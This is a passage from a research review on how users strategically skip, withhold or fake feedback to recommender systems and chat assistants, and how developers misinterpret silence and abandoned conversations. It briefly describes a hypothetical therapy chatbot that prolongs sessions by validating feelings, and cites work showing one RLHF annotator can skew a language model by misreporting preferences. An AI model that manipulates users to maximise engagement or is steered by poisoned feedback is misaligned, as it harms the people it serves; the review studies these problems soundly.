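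The paper proposes three interventions, each of which has a cost.

- **Over-representing minorities.** The platform can train its system as if the minority were larger than it is, for example by duplicating minority users' records. It then needs less evidence to recognise one of them, and they have less reason to exaggerate. But it will misclassify more of the majority.
- **An automatic incognito mode.** The platform can promise to ignore the viewing of mainstream items and tell users so. Folk-music fans could then enjoy the dog videos safely. The platform loses some evidence, however, and in the example it may stop recommending folk music to people with an empty record.
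- **A different cold start.** The platform can begin with items that people enjoy and that also separate the groups. These goals often pull apart, as they do here, where dog videos please nearly everyone and reveal little.

The incognito mode is the most interesting of these for this report because it would make a skip more informative. If users believe that watching a dog video has no consequences, those who still skip it probably don't want to watch it.

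In the models described so far, users hold back for their own benefit. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, point out that one person's clicks also affect what other people see. Of 100 people they surveyed, 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence others' feeds. In their model, mainstream users can improve the recommendations of a neglected minority by engaging with a niche item they don't personally care for. If they overdo it, the system starts to misclassify them as members of the minority. Similarly, a user might skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want it to spread.

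### How much foresight it takes to steer a feed

The planners in these models fully control their own behavior. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) instead models planning by the divided user from the previous section. This user's system 2 decides whether to start on each item, and her system 1 decides how long she stays with it. Shirali asks whether the user, instead of quitting, could teach the algorithm to show her something better.

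The algorithm in this model wants as much of her time as possible. Suppose tempting content holds her for 10 minutes whenever she starts on it, and better content for 4. If she always accepts both, the algorithm has no reason to offer the better kind. Her only lever is to refuse. If she starts on tempting content with probability *f*, and always accepts the better kind, the algorithm will get less time from tempting content when

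*f* × 10 < 4, or *f* < 0.4.

She must therefore engage with the tempting kind less than 40% of the time. At 50%, it still averages 5 minutes per offer, so the algorithm would keep offering it even though she had given up half of something she enjoys.

Even staying below 40% may not be enough at first, because the algorithm has no evidence yet of what kind of user she is. If most people really prefer the tempting content, it will show her that until her behavior indicates otherwise. In the hardest case, her best choice is either to refuse tempting content completely, which identifies her, or to accept it every time.

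Which of these she should do depends on how far ahead she looks. Let *r*(*a*) be what a tempting item is worth to her and *r*(*b*) what a better one is worth. Refusing means getting nothing now and *r*(*b*) at every later step, while giving in means getting *r*(*a*) at every step. If she values each step at γ times the one before, refusing is better when γ × *r*(*b*) is more than *r*(*a*). Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps she takes into account. It must be longer than

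*r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)).

This critical horizon is called the "burden of alignment". If a better item is worth 4 and a tempting one is worth 3, a user has to look more than 4 steps ahead. If they are worth 10 and 9, she has to look more than 10 steps ahead. Steering is hardest when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, though she also has less to gain then. A user with a shorter horizon gives in to the tempting content and behaves just like someone who prefers it.

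A small costly signal makes this easier. Suppose the platform adds a button that does nothing for the user except show that she isn't interested, and that pressing it costs her a little effort, *c*. The critical horizon falls to

(*r*(*b*) − 0.4 × *r*(*a*) + *c*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)),

where 0.4 is the ratio of 4 minutes to 10. With values of 4 and 3 and a cost of 0.2, she now has to look only 3 steps ahead instead of 4. With 10 and 9, it is 6.6 instead of 10. The button tells the algorithm what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to prove it by refusing everything. She can still accept nearly 40% of the tempting items offered in the meantime. The effort helps to make the signal believable, because people who are happy with the tempting content have no reason to spend it.

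Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A chatbot whose owner charges for each request might have several modes. A student may benefit from long educational conversations, so her interests match the owner's, but an engineer may just want a quick answer. A therapy chatbot might keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. The client's system 2 decides whether to start a session in that mode, her system 1 decides how long it lasts, and the algorithm chooses the default mode over weeks of therapy.

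If validating sessions last two and a half times as long as useful ones, the 40% limit applies to her too. To change the default, she would have to turn down more than 60% of the validating sessions and go without support each time. A developer who saw only that she kept closing the app might conclude she was losing interest in therapy. A button for "this isn't helping me" would spare her some of those refusals if she noticed it and was willing to press it.

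### When users are wrong about the algorithm

These models assume that users know a lot. Cen and colleagues (2023) assume that the user knows the platform's algorithm and the types it can recognise, and they call this a strong assumption. Haupt and colleagues also assume that the users in their game know the recommendation rule, but concede that real people act on "folk theories" of how a feed works. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. According to *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), people's mental models of these systems vary in accuracy.

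*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) goes further and predicts that most users generally won't behave strategically and will rarely consider the equilibrium the whole system would eventually settle into. That seems right about the mathematics, since nobody computes an equilibrium while scrolling through a feed. But expecting that a click will bring more cat videos is enough to make the cat-video user skip one.

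The exogeneity assumption fails even when a strategic user has false beliefs about the algorithm, because she still responds to how she thinks it works. If anything, false beliefs make her data harder to interpret. She may change her behaviour after reading a rumour, though the developer has changed nothing, or behave as before when the algorithm has improved.

Holding back may not benefit her if she is wrong about how a click affects what she sees later. Suppose she believes that a click will fill 80% of her later slots with cats, when the true figure is 20%. She skips and gets 5.0, but clicking would have given her 5.4. The platform also loses a click, so neither side benefits, unlike in the film example. Because she keeps skipping, she may never find out what a click would have done.

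Users with false beliefs would also depart from much of what the other two models predict. A folk-music fan who doesn't suspect that watching dog videos makes her tastes harder to infer will happily watch them, while a football fan with a mistaken theory may avoid them needlessly. An incognito mode won't change users' behaviour unless they trust it. A user who wrongly thinks that refusing half of the tempting content is enough to steer the feed will give up that content for no benefit.

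Since developers can't see these beliefs, they have to choose which mistake to risk. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a robot that takes people's actions literally with one that assumes they are trying to teach it. They prove that if the person and the robot want the same outcome, taking a teacher literally never turns out worse than treating a literal person as a teacher. This is because someone who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as she would by acting literally, and a robot that assumes literal behaviour is, by definition, the best match for someone who behaves that way.

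A further test used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid in which some tile colours lost them points. Some of these people knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would earn a bonus if it succeeded. Even from the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the dangerous colours at least as well as the robot that used a teaching model. One likely reason is that they didn't all teach in the way the teaching model predicts, since it described only 70% of them better than the literal model did.

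This is a reason not to assume that every skip is strategic. A system that added 2.4 to everyone's score for cat videos would correct its estimate of the planner's preferences, but it would also show cat videos to people who can't stand them. Taking skips literally is safer only in that it leads to better outcomes for the pair. The system can give the planner the feed she wants and still wrongly record that she dislikes cats, which will matter if the developer later uses that record for another purpose.

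The proof also requires shared interests, which people who help train one model for everybody may not have. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single annotator who misreports their preferences to pull a language model towards their own views can degrade the result of existing RLHF methods almost arbitrarily. Developers could use a method under which nobody gains by misreporting, but without further assumptions any such method falls short of the best achievable model by a constant amount.

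## Experiments and surveys on people who protect their feeds

When a platform changes its algorithm, it usually also changes what people see. If people then click less, the logs can't show whether they like the new videos less or are trying to steer the new algorithm. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a music player that chose songs at random, whatever its listeners did. The researchers varied only what they told people about the player.

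### The music-player experiment

The researchers recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual, then analysed the remaining 657. About 70% of these used Spotify or a similar service at least a few times a week. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it. The songs came from a set of 196 chart hits in 16 genres.

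At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend new music at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Only the first half had a personal reason to care how an algorithm would interpret their behaviour.

In the first session, everyone used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, the researchers split the participants again, into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long people spent on each song. The third group got no new information. Combined with the earlier split, this gave a 3-by-2 design. Since the songs were random, any difference in the quality of the groups' music was due to luck, so any consistent difference in behaviour had to come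 from what people believed.

People who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, used the player's other controls 6.9 more times, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds.

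The extra skips are a problem for anyone who reads a quick skip as dislike. By that rule, people who expected recommendations would have enjoyed the songs less, although they heard the same random mix as everyone else. Cen and colleagues think these listeners were sorting through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from.

The faster pace probably also explains much of the increase in likes. Every session lasted five minutes, so people who skipped more heard more songs and had more to rate. When the researchers counted likes and dislikes per song heard, the effect of expecting recommendations was too small to distinguish from zero, but the effects of telling people what the algorithm measured were still clear.

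### Planning ahead or following instructions

In the model behind the experiment, a strategic user cares how the algorithm works only because it determines what she gets later. The hint about likes or listening time should therefore have mattered more to people who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no sign of this, which they call surprising. The estimated difference was close to zero, but the margin of error is wide enough that the hint about likes could have been about a third more effective, or a third less, among people who expected recommendations than among those who didn't.

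They suggest that habit is part of the explanation. Someone who has spent years training Spotify may treat any music player the same way, whether or not she has been told to expect recommendations. People who did expect recommendations also seem to have relied on likes even when the researchers had told them that listening time counted, perhaps because likes had worked for them elsewhere.

Participants may instead press "like" to help the researchers, rather than to protect their feeds. Someone who hears that a study uses likes to learn what the public enjoys has a good reason to press "like" even if she gets nothing in return. Her behaviour still depends on her beliefs about the algorithm, which is enough to break the exogeneity assumption, but it isn't evidence that she plans ahead for her own benefit.

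This is close to the usual worry about such experiments, that participants do whatever they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues' best reply comes from the promise of recommendations. Each participant heard only one account of the study's purpose, which didn't name any behaviour the researchers hoped to see, yet the half who were promised recommendations behaved differently from the other half. The promise also led people under 35 to make 5.6 more early skips, but older people only 1.3 more, and a wish to please the researchers doesn't easily explain that difference.

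Their other argument is weaker. They note that people told about listening time changed how they used likes, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. But telling people that an algorithm will give more weight to one behavior suggests that it will give less to others, so cooperative participants could have inferred that they should use likes differently. They also cite a change in how much listening times varied among people told about likes, but it wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

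The experiment shows convincingly that people react differently to the same songs when they believe different things about the algorithm, but its evidence for why they do is less convincing.

### Likes that people didn't bother to give

The result closest to avoidance comes from participants who were told that listening time counted. On average, they gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than the group that got no new information. Among them, 23% gave at most one like or dislike, compared with 15% of the group that got no new information, and 3% gave more than twenty, compared with 13%.

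Nobody had asked the participants to stop using the buttons. They had apparently assumed that music services learn from likes, and many lost interest in the buttons when they heard that something else mattered more. They withheld likes because they thought likes were unimportant, so the missing likes don't show what they thought of the songs. If a developer had labelled every song without a like as a 0, as Meta did with chatbot replies that got no heart, the resulting model would have rated the same music lower for this group.

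The user skips a cat video because she thinks a click would affect her feed too much, whereas these listeners left the buttons alone because they thought a like would have too little effect. Both behaviors look the same in a log, but a correction that suits the skipped video would be wrong for songs that people had stopped rating whether they liked the songs or not. Cen and colleagues combined likes and dislikes in their main analysis, so we can't tell how much of the drop of 3.0 came from fewer likes and how much from fewer dislikes.

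### What people say they hide, and why

After the sessions, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs. But those who said they hadn't changed also gave more likes and dislikes when told that likes and dislikes counted, and fewer when told that listening time counted. Some people may adapt to an algorithm without noticing, so a survey would miss them.

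Cen and colleagues then asked participants, in an open question, whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it outside the experiment. The question included the example of not clicking on an advertisement for fear of getting many similar ones, which suggested avoidance to people who might not have thought of it.

The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten sessions. On average, it classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The 47% had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the share for the same answers could easily be 28% in one session and 66% in another. Even a reliable count would have combined people who press "like" to get more of something with people who hold back to get less. The 47% is therefore poor evidence of how common avoidance is.

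The answers, which the researchers also read by hand, are more useful. Several people said they didn't want an algorithm to pigeonhole them. One sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like, because it may be the only kind of song by that artist they enjoy. Another tries to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube by clicking "like" on videos they dislike, clicking "dislike" on videos they enjoy, and leaving the room while a video plays.

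Others were protecting an account from their friends. One gets nervous when a friend with different musical taste wants to search for something on their phone. Another keeps many YouTube accounts so that links from friends don't affect the main one. People also described using private browsing to check something without disturbing their recommendations, or to look up something embarrassing without seeing ads for it afterwards. In these cases the person may watch the whole video and enjoy it, but the main account has no record of it. They can appear uninterested in the video when they were only avoiding a record of watching it.

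People also sometimes "like" things they dislike. During the experiment, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song despite hating it, hoping to hear similar bands. If people do this, a developer can't simply ignore missing feedback and assume that every click reflects what the user likes.

*How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* reports similar precautions from interviews with 40 people recruited on Reddit. Some limited their interactions to things that matched their interests. One, who has no cat, was wary of searching for cat food for a friend. Another switched to a second account for a while and left the first one idle. But when asked about irrelevant recommendations, most people said they did nothing. One admitted to being "kind of lazy" about turning off notifications and just scrolled past. Reddit users probably know more about technology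 than most people, so inaction might well be even more common in a wider sample.

### Acting on a folk theory

Most people don't know how recommendation algorithms work, so they rely on what researchers call folk theories, which are informal explanations of what a technical system does. People form these theories from experience, rumour and guesswork.

*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Xiaohongshu (an app for sharing pictures, videos and text). Twenty described deliberately ignoring or swiping past posts to influence their recommendations, and 19 had started new searches for the same purpose. Li and colleagues call such behaviour, including strategic avoidance, "intentional implicit feedback", meaning ordinary-looking behaviour that a user intends as a message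 to the system.

Most of the skipping they describe involved posts that people found dull or repetitive. The paper introduces the idea with a design student who skips videos she usually enjoys in order to get something different, but her story is an illustration, not an interview finding. When someone deliberately skips a dull post, a developer can interpret the skip literally and be roughly right. Skips of repetitive posts are harder to interpret, because someone who skips the tenth badminton video of the evening may still like badminton.

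The interviews also show why people choose an implicit signal over an explicit one. One woman swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested" because she thought that if many people used the button, a post might not reach those who needed it. Another participant felt that nobody should mark certain posts that way, even if they weren't personally interesting, because they showed sides of the real world. Both had the button and knew what it was for, so a developer who took their not using it to mean they had no real objection would have misunderstood them.

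Twelve people had stopped using a platform or switched to another when their feeds became irrelevant or repetitive. One had watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and found his feed full of AI, so he stayed off the app for a while, hoping the feed would change. He saw fewer AI videos when he came back. A company might interpret this gap as waning interest, but he was trying to make the app worth using again.

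Sometimes a folk theory makes people withhold criticism. A Pandora listener quoted in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* said you have to be careful with the thumbs-down button, because using it on a cover version you dislike may remove the band from your playlist altogether. A listener who believes this may not press thumbs-down on a bad song, and a system that counts silence as satisfaction will play the song again.

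Folk theories also link subjects that have little to do with each other. Haupt and colleagues asked 100 American TikTok users what they would watch to get more sport in their feeds, and gave them only indirect options. Most chose a beard-trimming tutorial over a make-up tutorial or a song performance. To see less make-up, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half based their choices on which subjects they thought of as male or female. Someone who follows this theory and wants more sport might skip a make-up video she'd enjoy and sit through weightlifting that bores her, and nothing about either video would explain why.

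### How many people avoid things on purpose

Researchers have tried to use surveys to count people who steer their feeds. Fedorova and colleagues questioned 100 Americans in May 2025. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported a preregistered survey, with the analysis fixed in advance, of 234 TikTok users and 392 Netflix users. The table compares both sets of results with those of the earlier surveys.

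| Survey | What people said they did or would do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fedorova and colleagues | Had at some time avoided interacting with an item so that the platform would recommend it to them less | 62% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Took some action to curate their TikTok feed | about 60% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, TikTok | Scrolled faster past content they didn't want in future, or changed how they treated other content | 51% |
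| Cen and colleagues | "Talked" to an algorithm or "hid" things from it | 47% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Netflix | Same as for TikTok | 31% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Would watch things they now avoid so as not to clog their feed, if TikTok had a private mode | 9% |

The high figures and the low one don't contradict each other. The 62% includes anyone who has ever scrolled past a gruesome video hoping not to see another. Fedorova and colleagues didn't ask whether people liked what they avoided. The questions about TikTok and Netflix were about content people didn't want to see in future, so they too will mostly have made people think of things they disliked.

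Haupt and colleagues asked 100 people what they would do differently if TikTok didn't record what they watched. Fifty-nine would have changed nothing, and 14 of those said they didn't want to lose their personalised recommendations. Nine mentioned content they were keeping out of their feeds, which one described as "stuff that I like". These nine come closest to the case that causes trouble for developers, in which people avoid things they would enjoy. Another ten would have watched things they didn't want anyone to associate with them, such as embarrassing or risky videos, and nine more would have explored new subjects.

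With only 100 respondents, a result of 9% is compatible with a true share of about 5% to 16%. People were also imagining what they would do, which may not be what they'd actually do. The figure may be too low because they had to think of the answer themselves. Someone who holds back from certain videos without much thought could easily fail to mention it in a few sentences about a private mode, but would tick a box that described it. The wording of the other surveys pushes their figures up. For example, Haupt and colleagues asked which actions people took to curate their feeds, as though everyone took some.

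All of these people had signed up on sites that pay for answering questions or doing small online tasks. They spend a lot of time online and may think about algorithms more than most people do. The surveys support the claim that deliberate steering is common among such people, but they don't provide a rate that a developer could use to account for this steering when interpreting a skip.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compares survey participants' answers with those of "digital twins", language-model imitations of the same people. When asked about content they didn't want to see again, 96% of the twins of TikTok users and 94% of the twins of Netflix users said they would skip faster or change their other behaviour, compared with 51% and 31% of the people they imitated. About half of the TikTok twins also said that they never used TikTok. A company that tested its feed on such twins would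 greatly overestimate how strategic its customers are.

### Silence for other people's sake

Some people also avoid interacting with content for the sake of other people's feeds. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 people had tried to influence what others were shown. Of these, 20 had interacted with something for this reason and 20 had avoided interacting, so some had done both. Trying to influence other people's feeds is much less common than trying to influence one's own, perhaps partly because fewer people think it works. Of the 100 people surveyed, 92 believed that their behaviour affected their own recommendations, but only 57 believed that it affected other people's.

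Among the 20 who had held back, eight described trying to filter out content they considered harmful, and seven mentioned politics. One had avoided liking or commenting on a sensational news post because they didn't want to help spread misinformation. Two were thinking of privacy, including one who didn't want others to see what interested them in their mental health feeds.

The person who ignored the sensational post may have read all of it. If so, a platform that takes the missing like as a lack of interest will be wrong about the reader, but it will still do what the reader wanted by showing the post to fewer people. The mental health case is different because that user may want to keep seeing such posts while keeping that interest private. A platform that removes the posts because the user didn't engage with them will harm someone who was interested in them.

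### What the studies leave unmeasured

A ten-minute laboratory experiment can't show how a real feed and its users affect each other over months. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a working platform, where a temporary campaign promoted a social good. The campaign changed what people did, and the recommender learned from their new behaviour. The feeds shifted and the platform became more engaging, an effect that continued after the campaign ended.

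This is field evidence for the second half of the problem, in which a system learns from behaviour that had a temporary outside cause. But it concerns clicks people added rather than clicks they withheld. The paper also suggests that a well-designed campaign could uncover tastes people already had, in which case some of the lasting change may have been an improvement.

None of these experiments and surveys measured whether people held back clicks on content the researchers knew they liked. Cen and colleagues recorded what people did with each song but didn't separately measure what they thought of it. The surveys collected people's accounts of holding back but didn't observe them doing it. A study would need to record both a person's behaviour toward an item and their opinion of it, given somewhere they trusted the algorithm not to look. The 2025 surveys asked about behaviour similar to that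 in the music-player experiment, but they didn't test whether a change in beliefs would alter it.

The studies also didn't test users of chat assistants. Participants listened to songs, or answered questions about videos, shopping sites and social media, where the company offers an item and the user decides how to react. A chatbot user has to write something before getting a response, and can hold back at that stage too. The figures in the table don't measure how often that happens.

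## What chat logs show about abandoned conversations

Search engines had users who left without giving feedback long before AI assistants did. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) argued that people who leave a results page without clicking have often found what they needed. Search engine developers learned from clicks and usually took such exits as a bad sign. Li, Huffman and Tokuda worked at Google, whose results page had begun to show exchange rates, weather forecasts and business addresses directly. Someone who searched for "1 USD in GBP" could read the rate and leave without clicking.

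### Leaving because the page had the answer

To estimate how common such good abandonment might be, the researchers drew 3,600 abandoned queries from Google's logs for a week in autumn 2008. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked on a result nor searched again within 24 hours. For each query, they judged whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. The exchange rate query passed this test, but "free ringtones" failed because the user presumably wanted to download something. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that passed or might have passed.

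| Country | Phone | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues intended these figures as upper limits. When they checked the pages Google had returned, they judged that the pages had clearly or possibly answered 70% of these phone searches and 56% of these computer searches. If we combine the averages, the pages may have answered about a third of all abandoned phone searches and a seventh of all abandoned computer searches. A developer who treated every abandoned search as a failure could still have been right more than half the time, unless many of the users who got no answer left for an unrelated reason.

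The logs didn't record what users wanted, so the researchers had to guess. One researcher had searched for "iupui", the abbreviation of a university, while watching its team play basketball. The researchers would have classed this as a search for the university's website, which requires a click. But he only wanted to know the university's full name, and he didn't click on anything because the name was on the results page.

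*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) describes a more direct method, asking searchers why they were leaving as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five departures was unrelated to satisfaction.

*Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) reports that abandonment became ambiguous as search engines began to show more results that look like answers. Nearly every chatbot reply is an attempt at an answer, so the man who asked about his train refund had even less reason than a searcher to do anything further.

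A chatbot user's departure is harder to interpret than a searcher's for other reasons too. A dissatisfied searcher can click on the next link, which takes a second and is recorded, but a dissatisfied chatbot user has to write another message. A results page also shows several sources side by side, while a chatbot gives one fluent answer, and someone who can't compare it with anything may leave happy with a false one. People can pick up an old conversation days later, so a 24-hour limit would count some pauses as departures. Chat logs are better evidence in one respect, because a prompt usually contains more information about what the person wanted than two or three search terms do.

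### How often a departure follows a bad answer

Suppose an assistant gives 800 good answers and 200 bad ones. Users leave after 60% of the good answers (480) because they have what they need. They leave after half of the bad answers (100) and try again after the other half. Only 100 of the 580 departures, or 17%, follow a bad answer.

If users instead left after 90% of the bad answers, 180 departures would follow bad answers and 480 would still follow good ones. The share of departures that follow bad answers would rise to 27%, so a developer who counted every departure as a failure would be wrong about 73% of the time.

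In this example, there are four good answers for every bad one, so most departures will follow bad answers only if users are more than four times as likely to leave after a bad answer as after a good one. That could happen with a social chatbot, where a good reply gives people a reason to stay.

| Invented case | Leave after a good answer | Leave after a bad answer | Departures per 1,000 answers | Share that follow a bad answer |
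|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of dissatisfied users try again | 60% | 50% | 580 | 17% |
| Most dissatisfied users give up | 60% | 90% | 660 | 27% |
| Social chatbot | 10% | 90% | 260 | 69% |

The departure rate may not work even as a rough measure of quality. If bad answers rise from 200 to 300, departures fall from 580 to 570 in the first case and rise from 660 to 690 in the second. In the first case, a developer trying to reduce departures would mistake the worse assistant for an improvement. To know which case applies, the developer needs a separate way to tell good answers from bad ones.

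### Treating an exit as a complaint

Some systems nonetheless count an exit as strong evidence of failure. One of them, *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), looks for dissatisfied users in the records of AI agents, which are assistants that carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up a company policy and then querying a database. When TRACE finds a dissatisfied user, it looks for the instruction or document that misled the agent and proposes a correction for a person to review. The model doesn't change, so a false alarm mainly wastes a reviewer's time.

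TRACE's detector looks for several signs of dissatisfaction. For each sign *s*, it multiplies its confidence that the sign is present, from 0 to 1, by a fixed weight *w*, and it keeps the highest result:

*c* = max(*w*ₛ × confidenceₛ)

It passes the conversation on for analysis if *c* is at least 0.7 or if the conversation contains an "explicit" signal. An appendix to the paper lists three explicit signals, each with a weight of 1.0: a thumbs-down, a failed tool call and "session abandonment", which means the user ended the session abruptly. An abrupt ending is therefore enough on its own to send a conversation for analysis.

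Another appendix, with the detector's instructions, gives abandonment a weight of 0.5, so even at full confidence *c* is 0.5, which is below the threshold. A second weak sign, such as an irritated tone, wouldn't help, because the formula takes the highest result instead of adding them up. The same exit is therefore enough on its own under one appendix but never under the other. The instructions also describe abandonment differently, as giving up prematurely, with the examples "Never mind" and "Forget it". They require an exact quotation as evidence for each sign, which is impossible when someone closes the window without a final message.

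The published tests don't show which weight is better. Zhao and colleagues wrote 75 artificial conversations, 60 of them with a dissatisfied user. The detector classified all 75 correctly, but so did a language model that was simply asked whether the user was dissatisfied. The researchers planted an error in each of the 60 that the user later corrects, and the paper gives no separate result for exits. The next stage of TRACE would also work poorly on a silent exit, because it starts by comparing the user's correction with the agent's answer.

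Zhao and colleagues also validated TRACE on a company's real system, but they couldn't publish the data because of confidentiality. They chose the signals by reading conversations. That may have worked for the agent they studied, but a weight of 1.0 would mostly produce false alarms for an assistant like the one in the first two rows of the table.

*WildFeedback* (2024) makes a similar assumption about users who stay. Its labels for dissatisfied messages include "No_Engagement", for a user who doesn't respond to the assistant's questions, suggestions or requests for feedback. Someone who gets a recipe, ignores the offer of a shopping list and asks about oven temperatures could receive this label even if they were happy with the recipe.

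### Detecting dissatisfaction in what people write

Users' messages might be better evidence of dissatisfaction than their exits. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can tell from a user's next message that the previous answer disappointed them. They used a dataset by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The English part contains 107 conversations and 824 user messages, and 17.8% of those messages came right after a marked answer.

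The researchers measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. A detector ranks messages by how likely they are to follow a disappointing answer, and a developer chooses how many to flag from the top of the list. Precision is the share of flagged messages that did follow a disappointing answer. Recall is the share of all such messages that are flagged. Flagging more messages raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the AUPRC is the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about 17.8%, the share of messages in the data that followed a disappointing answer.

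The best methods scored about 33%, nearly twice what guessing would score. At a cut-off with that precision, two out of three alarms would be false. These methods could help a company choose which conversations to read first, but they are far too inaccurate to label individual answers.

Seeing the user's words instead of the chatbot's also made little difference to a small language model that Saito and colleagues had trained on the task. It scored 33.1% when it saw only the user's message and 32.0% when it saw only the chatbot's answer and nothing the user had written in response. That difference is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The user's words made more difference to GPT-5.1, which did the task without training on it and scored 25.9% with the user's message and 20.3% with the chatbot's answer.

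For some methods, changes in how a person writes were more revealing than a single message. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20.0% to 32.8% when it could also see the user's previous message. In one conversation, a user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop and then replied only "SHORTER", which is hard to interpret alone but noticeably different from the full request before it.

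Saito and colleagues also cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that dissatisfied users change the subject or make a different kind of request. These users, too, carry on without mentioning the bad answer. But satisfied users also change the subject. Given both the answer and the next message, GPT-5.1 labeled a satisfied user as dissatisfied because the user had sent a loosely related line of code after an explanation.

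The labels have two gaps. The researchers counted unmarked answers as acceptable, so the test treats a missing mark as approval. The data also omit users who left after a bad answer, because they wrote no next message, and these are the users whose silence a developer would most like to understand. Training on follow-up messages leaves them out too.

Nam and colleagues studied far more messages, from developers at Google, but judged them by tone. A language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. That was more than thirteen times the share of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At first the model often mistook pasted error messages for complaints, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate out what the developer had written. In a check, the model's labels matched those of two of the researchers for 85% of negative messages and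 69% of positive ones. The method works well for finding complaints, but it can miss a calm request for another attempt, which can be neutral in tone, as about three quarters of all turns were.

A method that estimates satisfaction without a follow-up message could be applied to the last answer before someone leaves. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, using 6,474 answers that 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5 while planning recipes, gifts, trips or ways to learn a skill. Language models read each conversation up to the answer and tried to predict the rating. The researchers counted ratings of 3 or below as dissatisfied and scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

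Models with no information about the person scored between 0.17 and 0.30 at detecting dissatisfaction. The best method scored 0.37, using a summary of how the same person had rated answers to other tasks. A detector would get that score if it flagged 37% of the dissatisfied turns and 37% of its flags were correct. On a subset of 20 users, replacing the method's small model with a stronger one, GPT-5.4 mini, raised the score only from 0.41 to 0.42. People seem to have different standards, which a developer can't learn from a single conversation, however capable the model. An assistant with access to someone's history has an advantage, but only if that person has rated enough answers.

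### Long and short conversations

Developers might also look at how long people keep talking. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 students. An earlier version of the study, *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that expressions of frustration such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a student would not continue. But students also tended to move on after stating how certain they were of something, so a topic could end after either success or failure.

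Nam and colleagues found that negative conversations lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. This is compatible with the students' behaviour, because someone may struggle for a long time before giving up. Part of the difference may also arise because longer conversations contain more messages that could sound negative. If every follow-up message had the same 8% chance of sounding negative, at least one would do so in 22% of conversations with three follow-ups and 53% of conversations with nine.

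*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) interprets both short and long conversations as signs of trouble. The study randomly assigned users' conversations with OpenHands, a coding agent, to different language models. Users sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers concluded that people were giving up earlier. But when the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found users sending message after message as the agent kept failing, and concluded that many messages often reflect trouble.

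Both interpretations may be right, but the number of messages alone supports neither, since GPT-5 could have finished the work sooner. Users also gave it lower ratings and uploaded finished code 16% less often, which is better evidence, although shorter sessions also leave less time for uploads. These comparisons cover only rated conversations. Users rated about 5% of interactions, and those who gave ratings tended to write more messages than those who didn't. Chen and colleagues found few other differences between rated and unrated sessions. They think users who don't leave ratings probably run into similar problems, but they couldn't check how satisfied those users were.

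### When a satisfying answer is wrong

Even a perfect detector of satisfaction wouldn't show whether an answer was correct. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct and some false. In four of the five groups, the assistant refused to answer either two or four of the questions. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5 and judged the accuracy of the answers.

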